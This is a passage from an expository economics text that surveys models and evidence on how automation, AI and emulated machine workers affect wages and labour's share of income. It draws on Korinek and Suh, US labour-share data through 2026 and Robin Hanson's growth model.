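Workers may also gain without any new tasks if the existing ones are complements. Suppose machines do one task and people do another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. As in the earlier economy of 100 workers, a tenfold increase in capital then doubles the wage and cuts capital's share of income from 33 to 5 per cent, because spending shifts to the human task. The human task also limits output, so even infinitely many machines could raise it by only half.

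Economists call this shift of spending towards what people have not learned to do cheaply "Baumol's cost disease", after William Baumol. The usual example is American farming, which employed 80 to 90 per cent of workers in the eighteenth century and employs under 2 per cent now. But workers still receive about two thirds of national income, and real income per worker is about 25 times higher, by Benjamin Jones's figures. Farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because of transport, processing, packaging and shop work. Computing shows the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user's productivity has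 risen by nowhere near as much.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this effect into the task model in 2019. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share. But as capital accumulates, the automated tasks become cheaper, which lowers capital's share if tasks are complements. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later added machines that keep improving at tasks they already do, which strengthens the second effect. The two effects can balance, keeping labour's share constant through decades of automation.

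Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much this process has contributed to growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If American firms had automated nothing new after 1950 but machines had improved just as fast, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines, because when machines improve only at a fixed list of tasks, the remaining tasks soon limit output. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

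In their simulations of the future, growth accelerates as automation produces ideas that make further automation easier, but bottlenecks slow the acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in about 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) illustrates such a bottleneck with computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert.

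The last few tasks matter just as much for income shares. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's work, reports that capital's share eventually falls to zero if some tasks are never automated, and that labour's share eventually falls to zero if all tasks are automated. In the baseline simulation, capital's share stays at about one third.

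All of this depends on people remaining better than machines at the bottleneck tasks. Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, accepts that machines make other tasks more valuable, but denies that those tasks will necessarily be left to people. Economists had expected many tasks to remain human because they assumed that machines could only follow rules people could spell out. But machines began to find their own rules, and Susskind collects examples of predictions that failed. A 2003 paper listed driving as a task that could not readily be automated, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. A 2015 paper included the same claim about identifying a bird from a brief glimpse, and an app did it that year.

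Susskind's model has two kinds of capital. Producing any good takes "traditional" capital, which only assists, and a task that either people or "advanced" capital can do. Better traditional capital leaves labour's share unchanged. As advanced capital improves and accumulates, people work on a shrinking set of goods, and both labour's share and the wage fall to zero. The fall in the wage depends partly on the strong assumption that the stock of traditional capital is fixed, so that using more of it with advanced machines leaves less for workers. The model's broader point, that the effect on workers depends on who does the complementary work, does not need this assumption and also applies to new tasks. A new task raises wages only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. Past experience is weak evidence that they can, because earlier machines could not compete for most new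 work.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh show this in a model where tasks are complements and differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do ever more demanding tasks. Write Φ for the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K for capital and L for labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work in an automated task. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, only while

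K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Automation makes this condition harder to meet because it spreads the existing machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Once the condition fails, there are too many people for the remaining human tasks. Some must do work that machines could do, for what a machine would cost to do it, and competition lowers everyone else's wage to that level.

One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.2. The table applies their formulas, with output and the wage both starting at 1.

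| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises the wage for most of the way, because capital is abundant and human work is the bottleneck. Then the wage falls by 85 per cent while machines take over another 8 per cent of tasks. An observer who extrapolated from the first 80 per cent of tasks would not have predicted this fall. Strong complementarity does not prevent it, since σ does not appear in the condition above, but makes the wage rise higher beforehand and then fall faster.

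In Korinek and Suh's model, investment can postpone or prevent a collapse in wages. Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the larger stock of machines makes labour scarce again. Whether investment keeps up with automation in the long run depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh think there may well be a limit, because the human brain has finite computing power.

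If there is no limit, the thickness of the tail matters. In the paper's model, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. The thicker the tail, the lower the percentage. With the paper's parameter values, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run, and σ is 0.5. The outcomes are as follows.

- Up to 9 per cent of remaining tasks a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. The wage grows at twice the rate of automation, and labour keeps a constant share of income.
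- Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital can't quite keep up. Wages still grow, but by less the faster automation is: at 15 per cent, they grow by 6 per cent a year. Because output grows faster than wages, labour's share falls towards zero. (The paper has it rising to one, which must be a slip.)
- Above 18 per cent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

These thresholds depend heavily on how productive capital is. Korinek and Suh assume that under full automation a unit of capital produces half its own value in a year. If it produced only a fifth and nothing else changed, the thresholds would fall from 9 and 18 per cent to 1.5 and 3 per cent.

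They also simulate four scenarios. The two for AGI are based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 forecast that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
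| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, wages end at little more than a third of their starting level by the paper's formulas, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In the fourth scenario, human labour eventually becomes scarce again, but only after capital has accumulated for years. So a collapse in wages would not by itself show that human work had permanently lost its value.

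The simulations illustrate a mechanism but are poor forecasts. Nobody has measured the tail of task complexity, and the model treats all capital as one stock that can move immediately to any task machines can do. The model also holds general productivity fixed. If automated research kept raising productivity, wages would grow again after the collapse, because a machine's earnings, which set the wage, would grow too.

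Korinek and Suh also ask what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government would not need to intervene until year 14, because rapid automation is good for wages until then. After that, holding machines back from some tasks would keep wages growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually approach everything the fully automated economy could have produced.

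## What has happened to labour's share so far

American businesses now pay their workers a smaller share of what they produce than at any time since the official series began in 1947. The share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Automation could explain this, but so could cheap imports, dominant firms, weak unions or a change in accounting.

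### What the figures count

The bureau's series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of American output. It leaves out government, non-profit organisations and owner-occupied homes. Pay includes benefits as well as wages. Self-employed people's income mixes pay for their work with a return on their business, so the bureau assumes that their hourly pay is the same as that of employees in the same sector.

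Labour's share peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, as the chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic, and dropped steeply in the year before the speech.

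The bureau often revises its latest figures. For early 2026, CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* put labour's share at 54.1 per cent, while Quartz (2026) put it at 53.7 per cent after the bureau cut its estimates of labour costs. The bureau revised the next quarter's figure only from 52.9 to 52.8 per cent. A revision of 0.4 points is tiny compared with the fall since 2001, but it is as large as many quarterly changes, so a new record in any one quarter means little.

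Another measure divides employees' pay by gross domestic income, which is all the income earned in the country. It was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than the bureau's partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings from pay, and because total income includes the rent that statisticians impute to homeowners. Comparisons with 1929 probably understate the decline, because far more Americans worked for themselves then, many of them on farms, and the later shift into jobs as employees should have pushed the measure up.

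### The steep fall since mid-2025

Labour's share equals pay per hour divided by the value of what workers produce in an hour. Its percentage change is therefore roughly the growth of hourly pay, minus the growth of output per hour, minus the rise in the price of that output. The bureau publishes all three for the whole business sector, including farms.

| Period | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Labour's share (approximate) |
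|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.4% | +3.0% | +2.0% | +0.4% |
| 2025 | +4.5% | +2.2% | +2.4% | −0.1% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | −3.3% |

A 3.3 per cent fall lowers labour's share by about 1.8 percentage points. In the last of these periods, prices rose about twice as fast as in the others and pay growth slowed, while productivity grew no faster. Almost half of the fall came in the spring of 2026, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 per cent.

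Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, mentions oil-driven inflation over that spring and summer. The United States produces a lot of oil, so higher oil prices immediately raise the value of its output and the profits of its oil companies, while wages adjust slowly if at all. Part of the fall in labour's share will reverse if pay catches up, but there was little sign of that by the autumn. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), so labour's share fell again unless output prices fell at least as fast.

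The table shows no jump in output per hour, although we would expect one if machines had suddenly begun to replace people on a large scale. Automation could still be a cause, because "so-so" technology displaces workers without raising productivity much. But a surge in prices better explains the timing of the latest fall in labour's share.

### Other rich countries

A technology that firms everywhere can buy should have lowered labour's share in other rich countries too. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate that the share fell by 0.1 per cent a year in the United States between 1954 and 2019, but rose by an average of 0.06 per cent a year in Japan and ten European countries between 1995 and 2021. That rise totals only about one percentage point, and the periods differ, so the safest conclusion is that labour's share did not generally decline in these eleven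 countries.

Karabarbounis and Neiman, by contrast, found a worldwide fall. They studied more countries over an earlier period, but definitions also matter. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton noticed that many countries' statistics include large numbers of dwellings and self-employed people in the corporate sector, while American statistics exclude most dwellings and all of the self-employed. When they adjusted the figures to make countries comparable, labour's share fell in the United States and stayed roughly stable in the other major economies.

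Autor and Kausik also argue that the falling share has raised American wages, accounting for 16 per cent of their growth between 1954 and 2019. Workers can gain from a smaller share of a larger output, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per hour is A × k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour worked and λ is labour's share. Suppose k is $250. Lowering λ from 0.60 to 0.59 then multiplies output by 250^0.01, a gain of 5.7 per cent, and the wage rises by 3.9 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25, and the same change in λ reduces output by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 3 per cent. Autor and Kausik use a more general formula that has the same problem.

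They acknowledge that their conclusion also depends on competition. If labour's share falls because firms have gained market power, owners take income from workers with no extra output to make up for it. The effect on wages therefore depends on why labour's share fell.

### How much of the decline is bookkeeping?

The figures for self-employed people have long been a problem in measuring labour's share. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), found that the official US method increasingly understated what the self-employed earned from their work, and that this understatement explained about a third of the published decline up to then.

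American tax law encourages people who own and run firms with certain legal forms to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. A surgeon who owns a clinic, for example, may do the same work for the same money but have it counted as profit instead of wages. More and more firms have adopted these legal forms. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall in labour's share of corporate income between 1978 and 2017 to this relabelling.

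Labour's measured share depends partly on whether statisticians treat spending on software and research as a running cost or an investment. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100 and pays wages of 65, including 5 to programmers who write software for its own use. If the software is a running cost, output is 100 and labour's share is 65 per cent. If it is an investment, output also includes the software, valued at 5. Wages are still 65, but output is 105, so labour's share is 61.9 per cent. The American accounts have moved from the first treatment to the second, and firms have spent a growing part of their income on software and research. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), concluded that treating this spending as investment accounts for the entire long-run decline in labour's share.

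Some of the change is real, because software is capital and its owners earn income from it, though Rognlie's software example shows that gross figures exaggerate what they have left to spend. Barr argues that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Housing matters a lot in Piketty's data but can explain little of the decline in the bureau's series, because that series excludes owner-occupied homes.

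### Robots and wages

Industrial robots provide the most direct evidence on automation, because the robot makers' trade federation counts them by industry and country. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some places were much more exposed to robots than others, because car plants use many robots and clothing factories use few. Local conditions might also affect how many robots firms buy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each place's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

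Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. These national figures allow for the benefit that other places get from cheaper goods. The losses in the places exposed to robots were nearly twice as large.

American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so total pay fell by about 0.75 per cent. If output were unchanged, that would lower labour's share by about half a percentage point, or somewhat more if robots also raised output. This effect is a small part of the decline in labour's share. Western European firms added about 1.6 robots per thousand workers over the same years, but labour's share held up better there.

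Studies of other countries found less harm to employment. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Robots did not significantly reduce total hours, although low-skilled workers' share of hours fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, but new service jobs offset the loss. Robots there raised productivity but not average wages, so they reduced labour's share.

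Robots are only one kind of automation, and software and other machinery may have had a larger effect. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in relative wages between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation of the tasks those groups used to do. This is much stronger evidence about which workers' relative wages fell than about how much national income moved from workers to owners.

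### Imports, superstar firms and bargaining

If an American firm moves its sewing to Bangladesh and keeps its design office and warehouses at home, its remaining American operations use less labour per dollar of output. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that labour's share fell most in industries where competition from imports grew most. Extrapolated to the whole economy, this relation accounts for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that labour's share lost over about 25 years. The timing also fits, since China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. But the calculation relies on differences between industries, and those most exposed to imports were also under the most pressure to automate.

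Labour's share can also fall without any firm changing how it divides its income. Suppose one firm pays 70 per cent of its income to workers and another pays 40 per cent, and each has half the market. The overall share is 55 per cent. If the second firm grows to 70 per cent of the market, the overall share drops to 49 per cent. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues examined American census records from 1982 onwards in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) and found that most of the decline happened this way. The typical firm's labour share hardly changed, while sales moved to large, productive firms that pay out little of their income in wages. Labour's share fell more in industries that became more concentrated.

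This pattern shows where the decline happened but not why those firms grew. They may have had better technology, in which case customers gained, or they may have shut out competitors. Simcha Barkai, in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), tried to distinguish the two by estimating the cost of capital, which is the value of firms' capital times the return investors require on it. This cost and labour's pay both fell as shares of income, while the share going to profit beyond the cost of capital rose. If machines had simply taken over from workers, the share paid for machines should have risen. However, some of this profit could be the return on brands and know-how that Barkai's measure of capital leaves out.

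Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that firms always had such profits but used to share more of them with workers. Workers in unionised or very profitable companies earn more than similar workers elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers estimate that this extra pay fell from about 12 to about 6 per cent of net corporate output between the early 1980s and the 2010s. Their explanation fits the fact that labour's share fell most in the United States, where unions are weak. But Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found little sign that it fell more in industries where unions shrank more.

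Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan quoted by Phillips, finds that the return on capital in American non-financial corporations has been unusually high since the pandemic. If owners had only accumulated more of the same machines, diminishing returns would have reduced it, so accumulation alone cannot explain the fall in labour's share. This agrees with the low estimates of σ. Automation of new tasks, market power and weak bargaining can all raise the return on capital while lowering labour's share, and Barr lists the same three as the explanations that research supports. The contrast with Europe favours market power and bargaining, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each of the three contributed to the American decline, and automation can itself make large firms larger and unions weaker.

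### How much could be due to AI?

Labour's share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind today's record profit margins also largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and thinks AI has so far only increased the concentration of gains in a few firms. Barr sees "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" to date, according to *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (IANS, 2026).

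AI may well explain some of the recent fall in labour's share, but a rough calculation makes it hard to see how it could explain most of it. Nonfarm businesses produce about $25 trillion a year, so the 1.8 percentage points that labour lost in the year to mid-2026 are worth about $450 billion. The major AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Even if that investment earned 50 per cent a year, it would yield $150 billion. For AI to explain the whole fall, the other $300 billion would have to be extra profit for chipmakers and for companies that use AI to employ fewer people.

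Few researchers have measured AI's effect on income shares directly. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini did so in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025), using patents since 2000 to measure how much AI each region develops. When a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent, or at most about 0.8 percentage points from an average share of 52 per cent. But patents show where people invent AI, and the firms that use it to replace workers may be elsewhere.

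Other studies measure jobs and pay. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, with little change in pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent on earnings or hours. All these data end in 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the effects of the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

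### Krugman on data centres

AI might reduce demand for labour even if it never does anybody's job. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026), Krugman cites an estimate that a large data centre for training AI costs $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers. Krugman also cites a forecast that the largest data-centre companies will spend over $10 trillion through 2032, and calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects this to lower wages rather than cause mass unemployment.

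The argument requires that data centres displace other investment. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) shows that since the start of 2023 American investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of GDP while all other business investment has fallen. In Krugman's account, AI companies' borrowing drives up interest rates. Higher rates hardly deter these companies, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and the cost of borrowing matters less for short-lived assets, but they do deter people who want to build houses and factories. During the technology boom of the 1990s other investment rose too, mainly because foreigners financed much of the boom, and Krugman finds no such inflow now. Data centres also compete for electricity and memory chips, and Liberty Street Economics confirms that AI demand has pushed up some prices for these inputs.

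Two lines moving in opposite directions since 2023 do not prove that one caused the other, because interest rates can be high for other reasons. The $700,000 figure is also a crude guide to lost jobs, because total fixed assets include houses, and a finished house employs even fewer people than a data centre. The loss of demand for workers is much smaller than Krugman calculates if AI displaces mainly housing, as he partly suggests, and larger if it displaces mainly factories and shops, which need less than $700,000 per worker.

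About 160 million American workers use $700,000 of capital each, or $112 trillion in total, and $10 trillion is 9 per cent of that. In the growth model, a 1 per cent fall in capital lowers the wage by a percentage equal to capital's share divided by σ. With a capital share of one third, removing 9 per cent of the capital that people work with lowers wages by about 3 per cent if σ is 1, and by about 6 per cent if σ is 0.5. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every dollar spent on data centres displaces a dollar of other investment and that none of the displaced capital would have worn out by 2032. It also leaves out any increase in workers' productivity from the data centres.

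By the same method, the $300 billion of 2025 lowers wages by less than 0.2 per cent. Crowding out therefore explains very little of the fall in labour's share so far, and Krugman doesn't claim otherwise. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), he says the share was falling rapidly before the AI boom and expects the boom to speed up the decline. His forecast and Daco's explanation of the past decline could both be right.

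### Engels' pause

Krugman compares his argument with Ricardo's. The best-known case of wages lagging behind output, the Engels' pause, dates from Ricardo's time. Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

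If the prices of output and of what workers bought moved together, these figures imply that labour's share fell by nearly a quarter during the pause and regained more than half of that loss by 1900. How far wages lagged behind output depends heavily on those prices. Gregory Clark's rival index shows real wages rising considerably faster in the early nineteenth century, which would make the pause shorter and milder.

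Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. Spinning mills, steam engines and growing cities needed large investments, but Britain saved too little to supply them quickly. As a result, the rate of profit roughly doubled, and the share of income going to profits rose while the shares going to workers and landowners fell. Capitalists saved much of this profit, and by mid-century the stock of capital had grown enough for wages to rise with productivity.

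High returns on AI could similarly end the crowding out that Krugman describes, if they draw in more saving or more money from abroad. But in Allen's account, wages recovered because new mills and railways needed people to run them, so accumulation made workers scarce again. Investment in AI may do less to make workers scarce, because another $8.2 billion data centre needs only about a hundred of them.

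## Hanson's model of an economy with emulated workers

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models wages in an economy where computers can do people's jobs, so anyone can add workers by buying computers. In his main example, output grows ten times as fast as before, while the wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a former research programmer. The machine worker he has written about most is the brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one. His 2001 equations apply to any machine that can do a person's job, whether or not it imitates a brain.

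### Counting machines as labour

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, in which he includes education and training. L is labour, but not only human labour:

L = H + U

H is the work people do, and U is the work machines do in their place. In the model, machine workers and people are perfect substitutes. Ordinary computers raise the marginal product of labour, as other capital does, and do not replace anyone.

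People either consume output or turn it into new capital:

Y = C + new K + P × (new M + new U)

P is the price of a computer in units of output, and it is the same whether the computer runs a spreadsheet or emulates a worker. Hanson separates computers from other capital because their price has long fallen much faster than the price of other capital. He takes as given the fall in P, the growth of the human population and the progress of general technology, A. He ignores depreciation.

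### When a machine worker pays for itself

By Solow's comparison of lending money with buying a machine, a computer has to earn the interest on its price plus what it loses in resale value:

yearly earnings of a computer = (I + c) × P

I is the interest rate and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. In Hanson's example prices halve every two years, which makes c 35 per cent. (His rates are continuously compounded. Over a full year, a 35 per cent rate takes 29 per cent off the price, and a 45 per cent growth rate adds 57 per cent to output.)

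Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, people earn £30,000 a year, and a computer able to do a person's job costs £100,000. It would have to earn about £40,000 a year, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person as they do now. When the price has fallen to about £75,000, a machine worker covers its cost at a wage of £30,000, and investors start building. From then on no employer will pay a person more than a machine worker costs, so

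wage = (I + c) × P

Two years later the price is £37,500 and the wage is £15,000. Wages fall here because the replacement for a worker keeps getting cheaper. In Trammell and Korinek's robot example, the price of a robot stayed the same, so wages stopped rising but did not fall once robots were worth building.

### From 4.3 to 45 per cent growth

With a constant interest rate, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. The number of computers grows faster, at the growth rate of output plus c, because spending on them keeps pace with output while each one costs less. Putting this into the production function and solving for growth gives

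growth of output = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × c) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. The numerator is then 1 + 0.4 + 0.7, or about 2.1 per cent, and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles every 16 years, roughly as fast as the world economy had been growing.

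Once investors build machine workers, labour becomes another use for computers. Its exponent of 0.25 now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population. The numerator of the growth equation becomes 1 + 0.27 × 35, or about 10.4 per cent. The denominator shrinks to 0.23, because each gain in output now pays for more workers, who produce more output. Dividing the two gives a growth rate of 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

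Faster growth also raises the interest rate. Under one standard assumption about savers that Hanson mentions, the interest rate rises by as many percentage points as growth does, for example from 5 to 46 per cent. By the wage formula, that increase doubles the wage at any given computer price. This delays the fall in wages by about two years, but only a continued rapid rise in the interest rate would prevent it.

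Hanson calls his numbers conservative, mainly because technology in the model improves at a fixed pace however fast the economy grows. In a variant where technology improves with experience, reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the variant has no steady growth rate and growth accelerates without limit. This sensitivity to small changes in the exponent makes the variant a poor basis for forecasts, and Hanson sensibly bases his main result on the version with fixed progress.

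He also argued that such growth was less absurd than it looked. Projecting from past changes in the pace of growth, he estimated a median date of about 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. He considered the date very uncertain, and no such change has happened.

### Wages and incomes from capital

Hanson gives the growth of output in each case, and the rest of the table follows from his formulas. The last column is for a variant in which customers still want some services from a human, perhaps for status. Those services keep an exponent of 0.05, and machine workers take over the remaining 0.20.

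| Yearly rate of change | Before machine workers | Machines can do every job | Some jobs only for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.3% | +45% | +31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Human wage | +2.8% | −35% | +30% |
| Earnings of one machine worker | | −35% | −35% |
| Number of machine workers | | +80% | +66% |
| Income from a fixed fraction of all capital | +4.3% | +45% | +31% |

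In the middle column, the wage falls to one thirty-second of its starting level after ten years, while the income from a fixed fraction of capital is 90 times higher. Human wages fall from a quarter of output to about half a per cent after five years. Payments for all labour are still a quarter of output, but nearly all of them go to machine workers or their owners.

The total capital stock grows by 45 per cent a year, so an owner has to reinvest most of the return to keep a fixed fraction of the total. If an owner of ordinary capital spent the whole return every year, their income would never grow.

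In the last column, the human wage is 5 per cent of output divided by the number of people, so it rises almost as fast as output. But if labour's exponent dropped from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, with output unchanged, the wage would first drop to a fifth of its previous level, and growth of 30 per cent a year would take about five and a half years to restore it. After that, wage earners would be better off than ever before. In this model, whether machine workers raise or lower wages therefore depends on whether a small part of the economy stays permanently closed to them.

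### The missing 23 per cent

Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77. If every input earns its marginal product, labour, computers and other capital together receive 77 per cent of output, and the other 23 per cent has no specified recipient. Hanson chose a sum below one to keep growth steady, and he describes the exponents as lower bounds on the income shares.

The gap is almost as large as the income of all labour, human and mechanical. Its most natural recipients are the owners of something in fixed supply, such as land. They would then collect 23 per cent of output as rent, and this rent would grow by 45 per cent a year even if they reinvested nothing. A person who held a fixed fraction of all the machines in the world could therefore still miss a large part of the gains.

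The growth result is also sensitive to this choice. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, to a total of 0.92, the doubling time falls from 18 months to less than six. With constant returns to scale, there is no steady growth rate, and wages might fall more slowly than computer prices or even rise.

### The rising sea

So far, machines either cannot do people's jobs or can do nearly all of them from one day to the next. In a second version, Hanson lines jobs up by people's advantage over machines, as Acemoglu and Restrepo later did with tasks. He writes a for the number of machines it takes to match one person in a job, and b for the border between the machines' jobs and the people's. At the border, employers are indifferent between the two, so

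human wage = a(b) × earnings of one machine worker

As computers get cheaper, machine earnings fall, but the border also moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, so a(b) rises. Wages rise as long as a(b) rises faster than machine earnings fall. They can rise forever if the human advantage has no upper limit and grows quickly enough along the line, but if it has a limit, wages must eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. Korinek and Suh's model depends on a very similar condition, whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

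Hanson gives an example in which people's advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. If output per person grows by 22 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. By his equations, output per person more than doubles over that time, while the human wage falls by about a fifth.

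In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an essay for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson illustrated this with a landscape of tasks, where height represents the human advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the high ground. The sea covers the tasks that machines do best, and it rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Each rise hurts the people who did the newly flooded tasks but makes the tasks still above water more valuable. For example, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised that of machinists and designers.

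If the human advantage over machines varies widely between jobs, machines take over jobs slowly as they improve. Hanson worries that the advantage may be similar across many jobs, so that a small further improvement would let machines take over a huge number of tasks at once. In his model, if the advantage were the same across many jobs, then with the growth rates of the last example the fraction of jobs left to people would halve about every 15 months. Their wage would fall at the full 35 per cent a year, because the human advantage a(b) would not rise at all as machines took over more jobs.

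He expects brain emulations to produce such a plateau. An emulation of an accountant is about as good at accounting as the accountant, and has much the same strengths and weaknesses at everything else. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that if machines are instead very different from people, it is more plausible that people and machines each keep many jobs they do better. The AI systems in use in 2026 learned from text and other data instead of copying anybody's brain, so the argument for a sudden flood does not apply directly to them, although the wage formula does.

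### What an emulation earns

The formula has machine workers earning just enough to repay whoever paid for them. But an emulation would have a person's preferences, and people today refuse jobs that barely keep them alive. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already explained why refusal would not hold wages up. ("Upload" was his earlier word for an emulation.)

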